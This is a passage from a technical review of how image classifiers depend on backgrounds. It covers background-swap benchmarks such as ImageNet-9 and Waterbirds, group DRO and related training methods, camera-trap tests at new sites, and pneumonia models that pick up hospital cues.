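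Accuracy also improved on some objects, which the average does not show. On tractors it rose from 71.4% to 83.0%, perhaps because the original photographs contained other things that the model could have labelled instead.

ImageNet-BG compares composites with unaltered photographs, so the drop in accuracy includes the damage done by pasting. The images with abstract backgrounds are a partial control because they contain the same cut-outs without a real scene. All 13 classifiers scored lower on real backgrounds than on abstract ones, by 3.1 to 9.4 points across all classes. This gap is better evidence of interference from the scenery than the full drop from unaltered photographs. It can't show how much a suitable scene would have helped, which ImageNet-9 uses Mixed-Same to measure.

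The choice of new background also affects how far accuracy falls. In *ImageNet-E* (2023), an earlier benchmark of edited pictures, changing the background lowered accuracy by 13.34%, but a densely patterned background such as leopard print lowered it by as much as 35.52%. Results from two swap tests are therefore comparable only if their backgrounds come from similar sources.

### Size and position

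Most composites leave the object large and near the middle, as it usually is in ImageNet, where objects fill about half the picture on average. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to test objects that are smaller or off-centre. They cut out the object's bounding box, filled the hole with an inpainting network, shrank the box to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner. The background came from either the same photograph or a random one. Both versions are composites, as in ImageNet-9.

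Of the five classifiers tested (ConvNeXt-Base, ResNet-50, CoAtNet, Hiera and MViTv2), ConvNeXt-Base did best. It classified 85.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and its accuracies on the composites, in per cent, were as follows.

| Share of picture | Position | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Centre | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| 1/4 | Corner | 76.5 | 60.9 |
| 9/64 | Centre | 74.4 | 50.8 |
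| 9/64 | Corner | 70.1 | 46.5 |
| 1/16 | Centre | 59.6 | 20.2 |
| 1/16 | Corner | 50.1 | 15.0 |

For a centred object, the gap between accuracy on its own background and accuracy on a random one grew from 12 points to 39 as the object shrank. Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points. A background gap therefore describes a model only at the object sizes tested. If the model will be used on images where the cows are small and distant, a gap measured on close-ups will greatly understate the background's effect.

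A classifier could use the object and still show the large difference for small objects. A small cut-out contains fewer pixels, so it is reasonable to give more weight to the surroundings, and some of the 59.6% may be correct guesses from the scenery. The 20.2% is harder to justify where people can still identify the object, but the study includes no human scores for comparison.

The rectangular cut-outs complicate these results because each box includes a little of the original background. Fatima and colleagues repeated the test with outlines from an automatic segmentation model. For the largest centred objects, ConvNeXt-Base scored 67.8% on their own backgrounds and 42.9% on random ones, a difference of 25 points, compared with 12 in the first test. The team attributes the lower scores mainly to inaccurate outlines, especially around small, thin objects such as insects. The background inside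 the boxes may also have helped the classifier in the first test. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, so it is unclear which difference is more reliable.

In a harder version, the team used objects from ten classes that are easy to recognise by themselves, mostly dogs. They pasted these onto backgrounds from classes such as snorkel and bobsled, which ConvNeXt-Base could often name with the object removed. The model's accuracy on the largest centred objects fell from 83.2% on their own backgrounds to 45.4%. With the smallest objects in the corner, it was 1.0%. The team chose these backgrounds for their strong cues, so the figures are not typical of the model's accuracy.

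Models that were more accurate on ordinary pictures did not always do better on the test images. A ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation, in which the training program distorts and mixes pictures, was right on 80.3% of ordinary pictures, compared with 76.1% for one trained without it. But on random backgrounds with the largest objects in the corner, it scored 36.4%, compared with 46.6% for the other. Further training on equal numbers of all 12 combinations of size, position and background helped much more. A ResNet-50 trained this way was right on 54.6% of the smallest centred objects on random backgrounds, compared with 11.8% for one without that training.

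Classifiers differ in how sensitive they are to an object's position, apart from any effect of the background. Nauen and colleagues moved objects around a three-by-three grid and found that, for ten classifiers with ordinary training, average accuracy was 18% to 24% lower in the outer cells than in the centre. A tester who changes the background and moves the object at the same time can't tell which change caused an error.

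### Newer models and generated backgrounds

Researchers still use ImageNet-9 to test newer models. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports background gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points for two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. These gaps are close to the 6.0 points of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 2020, although DINOv2 is far more accurate on both kinds of composite. The paper's own system had a gap of 2.4 points. Its first stage selects the patches of the picture that seem to show the object, and its second stage receives only those patches.

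Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, ran the test on three vision-language models they had trained on the same 92 million captioned pictures. They trained one with CLIP's method, one with SigLIP's, and one with a new method called LeVLJEPA. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's features, using original ImageNet-9 photographs.

| Training method | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
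|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds, because its accuracy fell least from the original photographs to either kind of composite. But those drops include the damage from pasting as well as the effect of the background. SigLIP has a slightly smaller background gap, though the difference of 0.2 points is too small to matter, since with 4,050 test pictures an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 0.65 points. The data support the conclusion that LeVLJEPA was somewhat more accurate on every version and that all three models depended on the class of the background to a similar degree.

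These gaps are about twice DINOv2's, but the comparison is unfair because the simple classifier learned from the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues had found much larger gaps after nine-class training than after training on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why vision-language models remain sensitive to backgrounds. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, a picture's features are roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, much like the scores that Kirichenko and colleagues found in an ordinary classifier. The study used this property to train the models on composites so that the background part matters less. As few as 50 cut-out objects gave nearly the full benefit, and rough outlines or even bounding boxes were accurate enough for cutting them out.

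The newest swap tests use generated backgrounds instead of ones taken from other photographs. *ObjectCompose* (2024) keeps the object and uses a text-to-image model to generate a new scene around it, so a tester can specify the scene in words. The resulting collection, ImageNet-B, includes backgrounds generated from the object's class name or from an automatic caption, and backgrounds with altered colours or textures.

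In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared two models on 20 classes from ImageNet-B and added a version of the images with no background. The first model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, matches a picture to written labels. The second is a diffusion classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. It adds noise to the picture at 50 different levels and, for each candidate label, has the generator predict the noise at each level. It then chooses the label with the smallest overall prediction error.

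The diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the background changed. Both models process the labels with the same text encoder, so the difference probably comes from how they process the picture. One likely reason is that the diffusion classifier adds up its prediction error over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

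## Groups in which object and background disagree

A background gap can hide a harmful combination of object and background, so a tester may instead pair every label with every type of background and score each combination, or group, separately. Two labels and two background types give four groups. A model that relies on the background should do worst in the groups where the background points to the wrong label.

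### How Waterbirds is built

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which records each bird's species and its outline pixel by pixel. The team labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The scenes come from Places, a collection sorted by type of location. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

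In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background.

| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

Unlike the training set, the test set has half of each kind of bird on each background, so that the rare groups contain enough pictures to measure accuracy. The validation set, which developers use to choose training settings, is balanced in the same way. To estimate accuracy on data like the training set, Sagawa and colleagues averaged the groups' accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the training pictures. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.3% on this average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

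The weights explain how both figures can be true. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate lowers the average by

56 / 4,795 × 40 ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

Getting every one of these birds wrong would cost only 1.2 points.

The background rule from the earlier bird example would score 95% on this weighted average but 50% if every picture in the balanced test set counted equally. Some later studies, including *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, count them equally, so "average accuracy" on Waterbirds can mean either the weighted or the unweighted average.

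### Worst-group accuracy

Let Acc_*g*(*f*) be the share of test pictures in group *g* that model *f* labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of these shares:

WGA(*f*) = min over *g* of Acc_*g*(*f*)

Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, doesn't depend on how common each group is. It is also the lowest accuracy the model could have on any mixture of the groups, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest component. A developer who doesn't know how often waterbirds will turn up on land can therefore use it as a lower bound, but only if the pictures within each group resemble those in the test.

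A model may score low on a group because the birds in it are harder to recognise, rather than because of the background. A tester can check this by comparing groups with the same label. If the model recognises waterbirds on water but misses them on land, the errors can't be explained by waterbirds being hard to recognise in general.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. If *L_g*(θ) is the average loss in group *g* for a network with parameters θ, *n_g* is the number of training pictures in that group and *n* is the total, the two approaches compare as follows:

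- Ordinary training minimises the sum over all groups of (*n_g* / *n*) × *L_g*(θ).
- Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest *L_g*(θ).

In ordinary training, waterbirds on land have a weight of about 0.01 in the average loss, so misclassifying them raises that average very little. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, however small that group is.

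To do this, the training program keeps an adjustable weight for each group. When it picks a training picture, it multiplies the weight of that picture's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights so they add up to one. It then changes the network's parameters by an amount proportional to the group's weight, so groups with persistently high loss come to have more effect. The program needs a group label for every training picture, but the finished network doesn't need one for new pictures.

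Group DRO alone was not enough, because a ResNet-50 can learn all 4,795 training pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. In separate experiments, they raised the penalty on large parameter values to 10,000 times its usual strength and stopped training after one pass through the data. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

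| Regularisation | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Regularisation helped group DRO but made ordinary training much less accurate on the worst group. When a network can't fit every picture, ordinary training lets it get the rare groups wrong. Under strong regularisation, the network with ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

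Even then, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To correct for this, the team added *C* / √*n_g* to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant they chose on the validation set. With the best value, *C* = 2, this added about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training focused more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

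A simpler method is to draw training pictures from each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method on Waterbirds, and equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds therefore came from showing the network the rare groups more often. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO still helped.

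### Training without exceptions

All these methods depend on the 240 training pictures in which bird and background disagree. Without those pictures, the background predicts the label perfectly, and only two groups are left. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background can then both have zero loss in both groups, so the group DRO objective does not favour the rule based on the bird.

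*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* tested a ResNet-50 with and without the exceptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

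AutoBackSwap, the paper's own method, gets the missing information from a person who marks where the bird is. In 287 training pictures, an annotator marked the squares of a 16-by-16 grid that contained part of the bird, which took a little over four hours. A small network learned from these marks to find the birds in the other training pictures. AutoBackSwap then cut out the birds, filled the holes with an inpainting network, and pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds at varying sizes, angles and positions.

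The study used two outlines for each bird: a tight one to keep scenery out of the cut-out, and a generous one to keep pieces of the bird out of the background. Keeping the bird out of the background seems to matter more than the quality of the fill. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining picture lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. In a separate test, the researchers generated the marks from CUB's outlines instead of using the annotator's, and accuracy fell sharply when they left out squares that the bird only partly filled.

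The result is strong, but two details make the test easier than it sounds. The Waterbirds test pictures are themselves cut-outs pasted onto scenes, so AutoBackSwap trains on pictures made in much the same way. The team also chose the training settings for every method on the version with exceptions and reused them on the version without, which a developer who had no exceptions could not have done.

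### Averaging out the background

Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training, or BAP, reaches similar scores by changing a vision-language model before it learns the Waterbirds task. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* bases the method on the additive property described earlier. To measure how closely a picture's features, or embedding, match the sum of an object part and a background part, the study embedded an object alone (*v_o*), a background alone (*v_b*) and the composite of the two (*v_ob*), scaled each embedding to length 1, and computed

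*S* = cos(*v_ob*, *v_o* + *v_b*).

*S* is 1 if the composite's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the sum. Averaged across 300,000 composites, *S* was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP. Networks of a similar size trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72 to 0.75, and DINOv2 scored 0.66.

A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees, so for CLIP the sum is only a loose approximation. Some of the agreement may also have nothing to do with the particular object and background. According to the study, embeddings of natural images all lie in a narrow cone, so even the embeddings of unrelated pictures point in partly similar directions.

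BAP uses the approximation in two stages. In the first, a frozen copy of the model embeds the same bird on ten random backgrounds, and the average of these embeddings becomes the bird's "anchor". Averaging preserves the bird's part, which is the same in all ten embeddings. The background parts average to something similar for every bird, with a remaining variance inversely proportional to the number of backgrounds. In the second stage, training moves the model's embedding of the bird on new backgrounds towards the anchor. The model is then frozen, and a simple classifier is trained on its embeddings of the Waterbirds training pictures.

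The study included a control model trained on the same kind of composites with ordinary classification and no anchors. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP.

| Model | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Control trained on composites | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% |

When the training data contained no exceptions, training on random backgrounds alone raised accuracy by 47 points, and the anchors added another 20. The gain from the anchors depends heavily on the version of CLIP. With OpenAI's original weights, the control reached 87.4% and BAP 91.1%, while with two other versions BAP led by 28 points.

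"Without exceptions" describes only the pictures used to train the final classifier. By then, BAP had trained the model on about 5,000 cut-out birds, none from the validation or test sets, placed against random scenes. BAP and AutoBackSwap both supply the missing combinations of object and background, so their results don't show that a model can learn to ignore the background from pictures in which the two are perfectly correlated.

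BAP also damages the model's ability to recognise scenes. CLIP's accuracy on pictures of oceans fell from 81% to 1%, and on classrooms from 93% to 0%. This loss may be acceptable in a system that only identifies animals, but not in one that also has to describe where they are.

### Models that never trained on Waterbirds

In a zero-shot test, a model gets the names of the labels but no training on the dataset. The table gives results for four of the models tested zero-shot in the two 2026 papers.

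| Model | How it chose a label | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-bigG-14 | Closest class name | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Closest average of 40 descriptions | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| SAM 3 | Class name with the largest outlined area | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Written answer, with an instruction to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |

SAM 3 outlines whatever a written prompt names, and Qwen3-VL answers questions about pictures. The second row comes from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, and the other three come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

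The two worst-group figures for CLIP in the table differ by 20 points because the papers tested different models with different prompts. Both models were trained on captioned pictures from LAION-2B, but ViT-bigG-14 is much larger than ViT-B/16. The prompts for the larger model were the class names alone. For the smaller one, the researchers put each class name into 40 phrases, such as "a blurry photo of a landbird", and averaged the resulting text embeddings. The fuller prompts probably explain why the smaller model did better, but neither paper varied the prompt and the model separately.

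Zero-shot errors are also harder to attribute to the background. "Landbird" is an uncommon word, and a model that doesn't associate it with sparrows may misclassify them in a forest as well as on a lake. The evidence is clearer for Qwen3-VL, because its score dropped significantly when the researchers left out the instruction to ignore the background.

### One-to-one and many-to-many pairings

Waterbirds has only two labels, so a misled model can give only one wrong answer. *Spawrious* has four dog breeds and six backgrounds, with 3,168 pictures of each combination it uses. A text-to-image model generated the dog and background together, which avoids the edges left by pasting, and a captioning model helped remove pictures without a dog.

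In its one-to-one tests, each breed has its own main background in training. These are the pairings in the version labelled "hard".

| Breed | Main background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

In one training set, 3% of each breed's pictures show a beach instead of the breed's main background, and in the other set 13% do. These exceptions show that the background does not determine the breed. Every test background was another breed's main background in training, so a model's wrong answers can reveal what misled it. With ordinary training, the most common error was labelling dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds were on snow, which appeared only with labradors in training, so the snow probably caused the error.

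In the many-to-many tests, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and snow in training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A snowy background in training narrows the answer to two breeds, so a network has to learn something about the dogs to tell those two apart. It can still use the background to choose between the pairs of breeds, because no training image contradicts this, but it will then fail when the backgrounds are swapped.

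*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports the following worst-group accuracies on the hard versions.

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.7% | 51.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.1% | 47.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG-14, zero-shot | 79.6% | 79.9% |

AutoBackSwap's advantage over group DRO is small when the training data contains exceptions and large when it doesn't, as on Waterbirds. CLIP, which did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds, has by far the best many-to-many score. The study's suggested explanation is that dogs are common in CLIP's training images and that these breeds aren't strongly linked to particular backgrounds there. A model's result on one set of groups therefore doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

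The difficulty labels can also be misleading. In the same experiments, ordinary training scored 34.5% on the one-to-one version labelled "medium", far below its score on "hard". For the many-to-many tests, the original paper and its published code assign pairings to levels differently. A reported score is meaningful only if the pairings are stated with it.

*Spawrious* never shows the same dog in two scenes, so a tester can't check, as they could with composites, whether changing only the background changes a model's answer. The image generator may also draw dogs differently in snow than on a beach.

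### Unlisted differences and wrong labels

A group test finds only the failures that its designers thought to look for. Somebody has to suspect that water and land matter, and then label the background of every picture. Training can still benefit when the labelled attributes are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train a model to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where gender was the spurious cue. They replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

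Differences between training and test images within a group can do more harm. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed CelebA so that the blond men in training wore no glasses and those in the test did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. The four groups had the same names in both tests, so a developer who looked only at the usual score would have had no warning of the drop.

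They made a similar change to Waterbirds, using only waterfowl for the waterbirds on land in training and only seabirds in the test. This should have made the task harder, but group DRO's score rose from 90.6% to 91.7%. Jo and colleagues attribute the rise to three landbird species that Waterbirds labels as waterbirds. A model that correctly classifies one of these birds as a landbird is marked wrong. The altered test group contained only seabirds, so it excluded the mislabelled birds. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the usual split.

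The species are the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists them as water species. The cause may be a text search for "tern", a seabird on the original list, since those letters also occur in "Eastern" and "Western". The correction added 3.5 points to group DRO's score, more than the difference between many competing methods.

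CUB itself has labelling errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version, CUB++, which leaves out 119 pictures because their true species is not among CUB's 200. Most such errors probably do little harm in Waterbirds, because confusing two species of gull doesn't change the label "waterbird".

### Noise and repeated use

Worst-group accuracy is measured on only part of the test set, so it is noisier than average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard error of 1.1 points for group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, which corresponds to about 650 pictures in that group. With only 56 pictures, the standard error would be about 4 points at 90% accuracy.

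Taking the minimum also makes the score too low on average. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups and the test has 56 pictures per group, the expected worst-group accuracy is about 86%, because chance will make one group look worse than the rest.

Training adds variation that these standard errors don't cover. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds include 60.0%, 62.6% and 74.9%. An improvement is therefore convincing only if the same study measured the baseline, preferably over several training runs.

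Researchers have also used Waterbirds so often that methods may have become tuned to it. They commonly choose training settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which is balanced and so has a much higher proportion of exceptions than the training set. In 2023, *Spawrious* cited group DRO's 90.5% as a reason to build a harder benchmark.

A model can have high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and still fail to tell similar species apart. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* replaced BAP's anchors with two random directions, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. When the same model had to distinguish two similar species in real photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 11.7% for one pair and 7.1% for another.

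## Tests at locations absent from training

Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 and Spawrious consist of composites or computer-generated pictures. A tester can also break the link between object and background with ordinary photographs, as long as they were taken in places that don't appear in the training data.

### Why a random split fails

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or motion. One camera may produce thousands of pictures of the same rocks and bushes, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose the camera takes three frames, a second apart, whenever an animal passes, and a developer picks 20% of all frames at random for testing. Each test frame then has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance that at least one of the other two frames from its burst is in the training set, so the network has usually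 trained on a nearly identical picture.

Keeping each burst together removes these near-copies, but the training and test pictures still share scenery, and every site has its own mix of animals. If one camera photographs mostly opossums, a network can learn to answer "opossum" whenever it recognises that camera's view, and this rule will work just as well on the test pictures. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019) point out in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* that the earlier camera-trap studies they cite all trained and tested at the same locations.

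The remedy is to split the data by site:

1. Record the site of every picture.
2. Assign whole sites at random to training, validation or testing.
3. At the training sites, hold back some pictures as a second test set, without dividing a burst between the sets.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the two test sets.

Without the second test set, a low score at new sites could simply mean that the task is hard everywhere.

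### Naming animals at familiar and new sites

Beery and colleagues used this design in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, with 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps, all in the American Southwest so that the species would stay much the same while the scenery changed. Ten sites supplied the training pictures. At those sites, pictures from even days went mainly into training and pictures from odd days into the familiar-site test. Nine other sites formed the new-site test, and the team used the last one to decide when to stop training.

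Alternating days between the training and test sets gave both the same mix of seasons. Splitting the pictures at a single date instead made the test harder, even at the same site, because the vegetation and species changed.

The classifier was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives its error rates on pictures containing an animal. In the "best frame" rows, the network's most confident prediction in a burst counts as its prediction for the whole burst.

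| Input | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, best frame | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Animal cropped out, best frame | 7.1% | 15.8% |

On single frames, moving to new sites raised the error rate by 22 percentage points with whole pictures and 11 with crops. Cropping halved the increase, which suggests that much of it came from the surroundings. But the error rate grew by a slightly larger factor with crops (2.4) than with whole pictures (2.2), so reporting only one of these measures can be misleading.

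Cropping removes scenery, but it also enlarges the animal in the network's fixed-size input, which should help at any site. The crops were hand-drawn rectangles, so they still contained some background, and cropping did not change the lighting or the camera's angle.

Training on more pictures from the same sites hardly improved accuracy at new sites. Accuracy on crops from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures from each training site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though the team expected a much larger number of sites to help.

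Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than classifying them did. Beery and colleagues trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and scored them by mean average precision, which rises as more animals are found and falls with false boxes. One detector scored 77.1% at familiar sites and 70.2% at new ones. When its most confident box in a burst counted for the whole burst, the scores were 84.8% and 84.1%. A practical system could therefore find the animal first and classify only the crop, but it would miss the animals the detector missed, in addition to making the classification errors on crops shown in the table.

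The iWildCam challenge applied the location split to 143 sites, with 70 for training, 5 for validation and 68 for testing. Entrants only had to say whether a picture contained an animal. The organisers' baseline was right on 74.1% of the test pictures, and the winning entry, which combined five networks, was right on 93.4%. Both figures are for new sites alone, so they don't show how much less accurate either system was there than at familiar sites.

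### Models that trained on another continent

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested newer vision-language models on animals cropped automatically from the Terra Incognita pictures. Some models were trained on pictures from the ten familiar sites, some on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of African camera-trap pictures, and some on no camera-trap collection chosen for the study.

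| Model | Additional training | Ten familiar sites | Nine new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| CLIP with adapter | Familiar sites | 79.5% | 69.1% |
| WildIng | Familiar sites | 84.1% | 75.8% |
| WildCLIP | Familiar sites | 91.7% | 84.5% |

The adapted CLIP scored 84.8% on African test pictures, so its accuracy fell by almost 69 points between Africa and the new American sites. Only part of that fall can be due to the background, because the two collections contain different species and the model had to recognise some animals that never appeared in its additional training. A better comparison keeps the test pictures the same. At the new American sites, CLIP without an adapter was right more than twice as often as CLIP with one, so the African training reduced accuracy there.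 This comparison can't show whether the adapter had learned about African scenery or about African animals.

WildIng adds a written description of the animal, which another vision-language model generates from the picture. The idea is that words such as "spotted coat" apply in any landscape. WildIng did much better than the adapted CLIP, but it beat Long-CLIP, the unadapted model it builds on, by only 2.4 points at the nine new sites.

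The first three rows also provide a control that the original experiment lacked. Those models' additional training included none of the American sites, yet all three did worse at the nine "new" sites than at the ten "familiar" ones. Across all nine models tested this way, the difference ranged from 3.5 to 11.7 points. For the seven models that trained at the familiar sites, it ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. The pictures from the nine sites are evidently harder, which probably explains some of the drop in accuracy that looks like a failure to cope with new scenery. Subtracting one difference from the other would not give a reliable correction, because the two sets of models have very different overall accuracies.

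### One site over time

A location split does not account for changes within a site, such as falling leaves or snow on the ground. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) focus on the practical question of whether a model stays accurate at the site where people use it. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, contains pictures spanning at least six months from each of 546 fixed cameras. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days and tested models on the periods in chronological order.

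BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model trained on pictures of living things, averaged 84.3% accuracy without further training, counting every species equally. Results varied widely by camera, with accuracy above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. The model also received a list of the species at each site. In a trial on ten cameras, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when it had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. Knowing the location is therefore very useful, and a species list supplies that knowledge so the model doesn't have to infer it from the scenery.

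One way to improve a weak model is to train it on earlier pictures from the same site. Jeon and colleagues tried this with 20 cameras and tested each updated model on pictures from the following period.

| Training at the site | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training on all earlier periods | 53.2% |
| Improved training on all earlier periods | 82.2% |
| Improved training on all periods, including later ones | 90.4% |

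The improved method changed far fewer of the model's parameters and corrected for the rarity of some species. The 8-point difference between the last two rows is a rough estimate of how much change over time lowers performance, though the model in the last row also had more training pictures.

Ordinary training did worse than no training at 214 of the 546 cameras even when it used pictures from every period, so changing scenery does not explain its poor results. Jeon and colleagues attribute them to scarce and unbalanced data, since the two most common species made up about 71% of a typical camera's pictures. Their measure of change over time covers only the mix of species, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost to vegetation or weather. There is some evidence about lighting. At the six cameras where even the improved method did more than 10 points worse than no training,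 the training and test pictures differed sharply in visual conditions, for example with mostly daytime pictures in one set and night-time pictures in the other.

### Pneumonia models at three hospitals

For chest X-rays, the site is a hospital. The object region is the part of the picture that shows the disease, usually in the lungs. The background includes the shoulders, the edges of the picture and the marker technicians place beside the patient to show left from right.

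Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They kept all of each patient's NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays in the same set, which prevents a network from recognising patients, though it could still recognise hospitals. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

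| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had a high AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test X-rays, but within each hospital it was no better at detecting pneumonia than the network trained there alone. The pooled AUC was high because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%), so recognising the hospital was enough to rank the X-ray with pneumonia above the one without it in most pairs.

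The value of that cue can be calculated. Suppose a program ignores the patient and gives every Mount Sinai picture a higher score than every NIH picture. If a share *a* of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and a share *b* of the other X-rays come from NIH, and the program guesses when both pictures in a pair come from one hospital, then

AUC = *ab* + ½[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*] = (*a* + *b*) / 2.

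In the full collection, *a* is about 0.91 and *b* about 0.80, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. A program can therefore reach a pooled AUC of 0.86 without having learned anything about pneumonia.

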